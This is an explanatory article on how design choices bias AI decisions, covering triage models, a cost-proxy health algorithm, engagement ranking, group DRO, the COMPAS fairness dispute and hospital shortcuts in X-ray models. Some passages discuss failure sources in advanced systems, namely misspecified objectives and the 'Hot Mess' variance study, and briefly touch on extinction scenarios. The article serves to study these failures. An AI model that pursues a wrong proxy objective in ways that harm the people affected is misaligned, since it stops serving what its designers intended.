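# How architecture, objectives and training data lead AI systems to biased or catastrophic decisions

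## What makes an AI decision biased or catastrophic, and where does design come in?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that turn information into predictions, recommendations or actions. Modern systems learn most of their rules from examples. Engineers influence a system's decisions by choosing its structure (architecture), the quantity it is trained to increase or decrease (objective), and the examples it learns from (training data). A poor choice of any of these can make a system's decisions biased, meaning that they repeatedly err in the same direction. Some researchers argue that such choices could also lead to catastrophic decisions, which cause harm so great that a society would struggle to recover.

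### The design of a hospital triage system

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, which is called triage. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in three US emergency departments that suggests an urgency level to the nurse, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. The system suggests level 1 or 2 if the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the suggestion with a short explanation and may overrule it.

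The model turns inputs into probabilities. Its parameters are the numbers that make it up, and training adjusts them little by little (Rudner and Toner, 2021, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*). The architecture is the fixed structure around those numbers, including which inputs each part can read. One option is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Another is a large collection of decision trees that each sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. The choice may matter little when the inputs are a short list of triage measurements. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, logistic regression and two tree-based methods were about equally good at identifying patients who later became critically ill. But models with similar overall scores can still disagree about particular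 patients. With any architecture, a fact that isn't among the inputs, such as how ill the patient looks to an experienced nurse, cannot affect the output.

Training needs an objective, a quantity to raise or lower. For a model of this kind it is typically a loss that grows as the predicted probability departs from what the hospital recorded. The designers care about urgency, which no record contains, so the three later events serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in. The fit is imperfect. A patient with a severe allergic reaction who gets an injection within minutes may go home the same day, and in the records she resembles someone who could have waited. (A proxy can also put whole groups of people at a disadvantage.)

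Designers want a model to generalise, which means performing well on patients who were not in the training data. Tests can make a model look better at this than it is. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of triage for children, randomly split records from 2020 to 2025 into training and test sets. Both sets therefore covered the same years, including the pandemic, and the paper warns that its results may overstate how well the model would perform in later years.

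The last choice is the decision threshold, the probability at which the system switches from one recommendation to another. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* reports results for a trauma model on 29,737 patients in the Dutch region of Utrecht, 920 of them severely injured. At a threshold that correctly cleared half of the patients without severe injuries, the model identified 91.3% of the severely injured. At a higher threshold, it cleared 65% and identified 85.2%. The higher threshold therefore spares roughly 4,300 patients a false alarm but misses about 56 more severe injuries. Missed cases wait too long for treatment, while false alarms use up resources and worsen crowding for other patients, as the review *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* notes. Better data can make both estimates more accurate, but someone still has to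 decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed injury.

After the three US departments introduced their system, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics group Danaher, attribute about 16 minutes of that 19-minute drop to the system. Shorter stays do not show that patients were assigned the right levels. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found no prospective or randomised trials and no direct evidence of clinical benefit.

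### Three meanings of bias

*Statistical bias* is the gap between a system's average answer and the true value. A model that estimates a 30% risk for patients whose real risk is 20% has a statistical bias of ten percentage points.

*Group disparity* is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who looked for such disparities in nine large language models, systems that learn from text and answer in text. They presented 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, changing only the social description of the patient, so the clinical facts cannot explain differences in the models' recommendations. The models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups, and advanced imaging more often for patients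 with high incomes. Good overall performance does not protect against such disparities. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found language models more robust than conventional methods when triage data shifted or went missing, but still had to test separately for bias by sex and race.

Statistical bias and group disparity can each occur without the other. Suppose a model overestimates men's risk by two points, underestimates women's by two points, and is used on equal numbers of each. Its average error is zero, yet a woman may wait longer than a man who is just as ill. A model that overestimates everyone's risk by the same amount is statistically biased but treats the groups alike. Some disparities also reflect real differences. Older patients, for example, may be rated urgent more often because more of them are seriously ill. Calling a disparity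 unjust requires a further argument about what people are owed.

*Inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. In 1980, Mitchell defined bias as any basis, apart from agreement with the examples, for choosing one generalisation over another. Gordon and desJardins later broadened this definition. Inductive bias is not necessarily a fault, and every learner needs it.

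Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that a learner that starts by treating all rules as equally likely learns nothing from examples about unseen cases. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. The 16 unseen inputs could each give any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the examples. Exactly 19¹⁵ of those rules produce each possible answer for 0. The learner therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw the examples.

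Most people would guess 0, on the rule that each number gives itself. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits all three cases, and it gives 9. The second rule looks contrived, but limiting a learner to a small family of rules, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck, does not favour the first. Ebtekar and colleagues give a family of 361 rules that includes the second, and the family of straight lines that includes the first is exactly the same size. Experience with earlier problems does not help by itself either, because "problems like this usually have simple answers" also generalises from seen cases to unseen ones, and the same count applies to it.

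The count treats all rules as equally likely, but the real world seems to be more orderly than that. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real data mostly have low complexity, meaning that a short program could generate them, and that neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, also favor low complexity. Even untrained language models with random parameters were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences. If so, a single preference for simplicity, which is itself an inductive bias, can serve many problems, and designers need not tailor a learner to each. What counts as simple also depends on the language of description. For example, a preference for low-degree polynomials would do well on the rule "each number gives itself" but very badly on a rule that rounds down to the nearest ten.

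A triage model also generalizes from its examples to new patients using a preference that does not come from those examples. When there are few records, as for a rare disease, that preference largely determines the model's output. If it is wrong for those patients, it can lead to statistical bias or group disparity.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Suppose the true value is 10. One system answers 13 every time. Another answers 7 or 13 equally often. Both are always off by 3, so both have a mean squared error of 9. A standard identity separates them:

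mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is statistical bias, the average answer minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. The first system averages 13, so its bias is 3 and its variance 0, and all of the 9 is bias squared. The second averages 10, so its bias is 0 and all of the 9 is variance. To see why the identity holds, write each error as (answer − average answer) + (average answer − true value) and square it. The two squares average to the variance and the squared bias, and the cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero. (If the true value itself fluctuates, that noise adds a third term.)

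The two systems need different remedies, because averaging many answers gives a result close to 10 for the second system but always gives 13 for the first.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this kind of split to language models released in 2025. They usually put each question to a fixed model at least 30 times and measured what share of its error came from variance. That share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions alike. Larger models erred more consistently on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

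A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, criticized that conclusion because "incoherence" measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a tiny variance and a far tinier bias would count as highly "incoherent" even though it hardly errs at all. In a reply, the research team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligent systems. They maintained that such a model would be safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because its errors would not push in the same direction from one run to the next. They made a large exception for models trained on a wrong objective.

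### Where a failure comes from

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the distance between the objective the designers intended and the one they used, and the distance between the objective they used and the model's average behaviour. Variance adds a third source of failure, so a system can fail because the objective was wrong, because the model did not learn it, or because the model carried it out inconsistently. A triage model that correctly predicts that the allergic patient will go home has learned its objective, but the objective was wrong. A model that rates patients as urgent merely because they came by ambulance has not learned to predict who needs critical care. A language model that assigns the same patient level 2 on one run and level 4 on the next is carrying out its task inconsistently.

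The distinction matters because better learning can increase bias when the objective is wrong. Suppose again that the true value is 10, but the objective gives its best score to 12. A half-trained model that averages 11 has a bias of 1. More training brings the average to 12, which earns the best score but doubles the bias. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models improve, the other two sources of error will shrink and a wrong objective will become the main one. They believe their own tasks involved no meaningful error from a wrong objective, so their measurements cannot show how large it is elsewhere.

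Rudner and Toner compare the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy built into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Their example is a robot that has to move a mug without breaking anything. Its designers might write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. If the mug breaks, they cannot tell from the breakage alone whether the formula was wrong or the robot failed to follow it. A good specification does not rule out harm either, since the designers may have malicious aims or be indifferent to the damage.

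### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm that is severe, widespread and hard to reverse. A navigation app that sends a million drivers down a slow road does widespread harm that is neither severe nor lasting. A triage system that assigns a heart attack patient to level 4 may kill the patient. Such a death is irreversible, and catastrophic in the everyday sense for the patient and family, but the error falls outside this definition because it affects so few people. The same error in a model used by thousands of hospitals would come closer to meeting it. The definition treats catastrophe separately because claims about it need their own evidence, not because one death matters less than another.

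Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a higher threshold in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserving the word "existential" for human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. A civilisation-scale disaster need not qualify if people survive and can recover both their institutions and their influence over events. Marklund and colleagues use a narrower, formal definition in their mathematical work on imperfect objectives. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that research on badly specified objectives can establish that a type of failure exists, but cannot by itself establish a probability of extinction. That would also require showing how the harm spreads, why nobody stops it, and why recovery fails.

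Bias and catastrophe could share a cause, since a badly chosen proxy could distort a triage level or the behaviour of a far more powerful system. It is harder to infer the risk of one from evidence of the other, because researchers measure bias over thousands of ordinary decisions, whereas a catastrophe might follow from a single decision unlike any in the test data. The possible damage also depends on how much power the system has. A triage tool with a marked group disparity can do only limited damage while a nurse makes the final decision, but a system that passes every test for disparity may control something where any failure is unacceptable.

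## How does the choice of objective disadvantage some people?

Triage designers train their model on recorded events because records don't include urgency itself. US health systems have the same problem with care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients with the greatest need, but records don't include need either. The developers of one widely used tool chose to predict a different quantity, and that choice favoured White patients over Black patients.

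### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on unusual access to this tool's inputs, objective and scores, along with patients' later health. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year.

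A patient's cost depends on how much care the patient gets, as well as on how much the patient needs. Cost looks like a reasonable choice because sick people use more care, insurers record every payment, and one aim of the programmes is to save money.

Suppose a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of 90 or more, and group B receives 70% of group A's spending at equal need. If need is scaled to equal cost for members of A, they get in at a need of 90, but members of B get in only at about 129 (90 / 0.7). Someone in B with a need of 120 costs 84 and stays out, while someone in A with a need of 95 gets in. The model in this example predicts cost perfectly, so more data or a better architecture would not help.

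The real data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score. These measurements are a useful check because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, which could make a count of diagnoses misleading.

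Black and White patients given the same score by the tool went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The disparity came from the link between cost and illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing average spending would have hidden this, since Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

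Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that distrust or doctors' own biases may also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

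To see how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
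| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a developer looking only at overall performance could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A better-known figure from the study, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that did not use the new target. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the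 patients at the margin were equally ill.

Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have cleared this model because they would have accepted cost as reliable and well measured. On this view, the developers erred before any modelling, when they let cost represent need for people with unequal access to care. That seems right, but chronic conditions are also a proxy, since health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most from care management. If a nurse can do more for someone with two badly managed conditions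 than for someone with six well-managed ones, choosing patients by a perfect measure of illness would still send some help to the wrong people.

### Engagement as a stand-in for value

Social media companies would like to show people posts they are glad to have seen, but the data they can record is engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent on a post. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

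*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this target with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 US users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The study also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either list, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the ranking from the user's own choices. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

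The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets were spread). They were also more hostile to the political side that the person writing opposed, by 0.24 SD, and they left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents, by 0.17 SD. When asked which tweets they wanted to see, users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, by 0.06 SD, but they preferred the chronological list for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to what users valued in political content.

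These effects are modest. The survey recorded reactions to single tweets, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps. Those experiments could not detect whether people write angrier posts over time as they learn that anger gets them readers.

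The obvious alternative is to rank by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets using that person's survey answers. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The user's political opponents therefore gained little from the change and were heard less. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this. With only twenty tweets per person, though, the simulation is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

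### Averages and small groups

Twitter's ranking was a slight improvement on average across all tweets, but that average hid the fact that it was worse on political tweets. An average can also hide poor results for groups of people during training. The usual objective is the average loss over all training examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose 95% of people belong to group A and 5% to group B, and that training could produce either of two models:

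| | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 30% | 3.40% |
| Model 2 | 3% | 12% | 3.45% |

Training to minimize the average error selects Model 1. Model 2 lowers group B's error by 18 percentage points and raises group A's by only one, but A is 19 times as large, so a one-point increase for A outweighs any decrease of less than 19 points for B. This happens even if the developers have no view about B or don't know that it exists.

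Real classifiers can show gaps at least this wide. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a model that sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic was right on only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people. A website that deleted whatever this model flagged would delete more than half of those comments.

### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows which groups matter can change the objective. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which computes the average loss for each group and minimises the largest of these averages. In the example above, this means comparing 30% with 12%, so group DRO picks Model 2.

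The training program keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of examples, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the model's parameters more strongly for examples from heavily weighted groups. As the loss for a group falls, its weight falls relative to the others. The developers must label the group of every training example, but the finished model does not need group labels for new cases.

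Sagawa and colleagues built a set of images called Waterbirds to test the method. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water, usually the matching one. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. A model that ignored the bird and looked only at the background would therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly. (The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.)

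After ordinary training on the average loss, the model classified 97.0% of test images correctly, but only 63.7% in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy to 93.5%. A simpler method, which showed the model equal numbers of examples from each group, reached 88.0% in the worst group and 95.1% on average.

Group DRO more than doubles the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%. In a thousand images with the same mix as the training data, it makes about 35 more mistakes, though only about 12 of those thousand images show a waterbird on land. If every mistake matters equally and the mix never changes, ordinary training is better. Group DRO may be better if mistakes matter more when they repeatedly affect the same people, or if the mix changes. Its accuracy in its worst group is 91.4%, so its accuracy on any mixture of the four groups will be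 at least that high, as long as the images within each group stay similar.

Changing the objective alone was not enough. Large neural networks can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the largest group loss is about as low as the average. On a second task, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, both objectives produced nearly perfect training results and the same 41.1% accuracy in the worst group of test images. The networks had fitted the rare training cases without learning to classify new ones reliably. Group DRO helped once the researchers prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or penalising large parameters. In their final comparison on this task, it reached 88.9% accuracy in the worst group, against 47.8% for ordinary training.

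Later results make the objective look even less decisive. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned each method over 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. Ordinary training now reached 85.5% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, and group DRO reached 87.1%. The best result, 89.1%, came from discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest. This left 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 in each of four groups, to train a network that had already learned from a large general collection of photographs. Group DRO was clearly ahead on only one of four tasks, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%.

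When developers chose the final model by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. An organisation without any group labels can't measure worst-group accuracy, so it may choose a model that fails some people even when a better one is available.

How the groups are balanced also matters. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), discarding examples, repeating them and giving them more weight led to very different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, while average accuracy hardly changed. All these methods protect only the groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group and found that most existing methods then lost worst-group accuracy.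 The method it proposes held up better, though its developers ran the tests. A hospital that balances its data by sex could have the same problem if the women it later treats are much older than the women in its records.

### Where the threshold falls

A model with a well-chosen target and calibrated probabilities can still disadvantage a group when a programme uses a score threshold to select people. According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to receive less extreme scores, so a programme that selects the people with the highest scores will tend to pick too few members of these groups.

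Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups will become seriously ill. Group A has detailed medical records, so a model can give a fifth of its members a risk of 80% and the rest a risk of 5%. Group B has almost no records, so the model gives everyone in it a risk of 20%. Both sets of scores are accurate on average, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. But a programme that admits only people with a risk above 50% will take a fifth of group A and nobody from group B, although members of both groups are equally likely to become ill.

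Lowering the threshold to 15% would admit everyone in B but still only a fifth of A. The only thresholds that select similar shares of both groups are those that admit everyone or no one. Better records for group B would solve the problem. Until they exist, the programme could reserve places for B or examine its members another way.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

People who want to check whether a threshold treats groups fairly have several measures to choose from. For a tool that labels defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend, four quantities matter:

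- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labels high-risk anyway, out of all who do not reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.

It seems reasonable to ask for an equal PPV in both groups, so that the label means the same for everyone. It seems just as reasonable to ask for equal error rates, so that people who will not reoffend run the same risk of a false alarm whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect tool cannot do both when the base rates differ, because

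FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN(1−FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false high-risk labels, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. If the base rate in the first group is 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool labels 350 of them high-risk. Those 350 make up 70% of everyone it labels high-risk, so it also wrongly labels 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 30%. If the base rate in the second group is 0.3, the tool correctly labels 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 90 of the other 700 people, or about 13%. A high-risk label is equally reliable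 in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group.

Equalising the error rates makes the PPV unequal. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, the PPV is 78% in the first group and 60% in the second. A high-risk label is therefore wrong for 22% of the people who get it in the first group and 40% in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. They start from calibration, which means that of the people given a risk of, say, 40%, about 40% reoffend, in each group. They also require the average score of reoffenders, y, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of everyone else, x. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members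 who reoffend. For a group with base rate p, this means that

(1−p)x + py = p

which rearranges to x/(1−y) = p/(1−p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. The only way out is perfect prediction, where reoffenders all score 1, everyone else scores 0 and the division no longer makes sense.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Chouldechova reanalysed the data for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants and described both sides of the argument that followed ProPublica's analysis.

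ProPublica compared errors by race and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were only about half as likely as White defendants to have a low-risk score. Black defendants who would not have reoffended have a serious complaint, because their race is associated with a much higher chance of being wrongly scored as high-risk.

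Northpointe replied that defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, found that the scores were calibrated. Calibration matters because if a score of 7 meant a lower risk for Black defendants than for White ones, a judge who took it at face value would be too harsh on Black defendants.

Both sides were factually correct. In the county's records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates. If the PPVs and FNRs were both equal, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which widened the gap.

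Differences in criminal history account for only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. But Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that a record of earlier offences can reflect racial bias in policing, in which case adjusting for it hides some of the unfairness.

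The harm from unequal false positive rates depends on how a court uses the score. Suppose defendants scored as high-risk receive twelve months in prison and those scored as low-risk receive none. With the false positive rates of 30% and 13% from the earlier example, people who would not have reoffended serve about two months longer on average if they belong to the group with the higher rate. If a high score instead led to help with housing or addiction, the same false positives would give that group more help.

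The theorem does not defend COMPAS, because it shows that some inequality had to remain, but not that the false positive rates had to differ by as much as they did. Chouldechova found that letting the PPVs differ even slightly allowed a wide range of error rates. By contrast, keeping the PPVs equal and forcing the false positive rates to match would have made the tool miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. One way to let the PPVs differ is to use a separate threshold for each race, but then two defendants with the same score may receive different treatment because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

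The formula applies to anyone who sorts people into high and low risk, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer human judges. A judge who decides without software faces the same conflict, usually without statistics that would reveal it. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which data-driven instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and does not want courts to abandon these instruments.

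Both sides of the COMPAS debate measured reoffending by records of who got caught, which may be the debate's weakest point because many offenders are never caught. In the national figures for 2015 that Chouldechova quotes, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If, hypothetically, 60% of each group reoffended and the police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the White ones, the records would show rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County, even though the true rates were equal. A score calibrated to those records would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to White ones and still pass Northpointe's test. Similarly, the care-management tool predicted cost about equally well for both races but underestimated how ill Black patients were.

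## How does the selection of training data bias a model?

Most training data are incomplete. Police records, for example, omit offenders who are never caught. The people who collect data choose whose cases to include, some outcomes never become known, and filters remove some of the remaining data. Once a system is in use, its decisions also affect which new cases are recorded. Each of these forms of selection can bias a model even if its objective is well chosen.

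### Who is in the sample

A model that works well at the hospitals that supplied its training data may do worse elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia, then tested it on new scans from those two hospitals and on scans from Indiana.

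The measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 at the hospitals that supplied its training data but 0.815 in Indiana.

Much of the higher figure came from recognising which hospital had produced a scan. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and 1.2% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital was nearly as useful as examining the lungs. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If you draw one scan with pneumonia and one without, ranking them by hospital alone puts them in the right order 73% of the time. In another 25% of draws, both scans come from the same hospital, and random guessing gets half of those right. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and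 Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for ranking by hospital alone. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the scans come from the same one, and the network's AUC fell to 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

The team trained a second network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from each of these two hospitals. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital from most regions of the image, so cropping out the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

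To check whether differences in pneumonia rates were causing the problem, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at familiar hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
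| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better at familiar hospitals and generally worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, and even the margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. The gaps between the two columns are clearer, and they are statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

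The hospitals scanned different kinds of patients. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all of outpatients. The labels also differed. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's scans counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Training on data from one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told the two groups of images apart without error in the test set. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

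### Equal test scores, different models

At the two training hospitals the shortcut improved predictions, so a method designed to get the best test score will tend to adopt it. In other cases the shortcut and the sound rule fit the data equally well. Suppose that in a hospital's triage records all the patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and no others, came by ambulance. A model that relies on blood pressure and a model that relies on arrival by ambulance will make identical predictions on these records, and testing them on more records like these cannot distinguish them. But if a relative drives a patient with low blood pressure to hospital, the second model will leave that patient waiting.

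D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. Which one it does produce may depend on choices that developers make for convenience. One is the random seed, a number that determines such things as the model's starting parameters. (The outcome isn't pure chance, since networks tend to favour simple rules.)

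To detect the problem, the researchers trained the same system repeatedly with small changes, such as a new random seed, that left its ordinary test score the same. They then ran stress tests, which check a model under particular conditions, for example by comparing accuracy across groups of people, degrading the images, or changing one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes. The copies performed differently on these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A mismatch between the training data and the new conditions cannot fully explain this, because it should have made all the copies worse in much the same way.

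A hospital that retrains its triage model might introduce a disparity between patient groups that the old version did not have, even if the model's overall score stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can steer training towards sound rules without lowering ordinary performance. For example, a developer could train ten copies of a model and keep the one that does best on stress tests, although this only protects against problems that somebody thought to test for.

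### Outcomes that nobody observes

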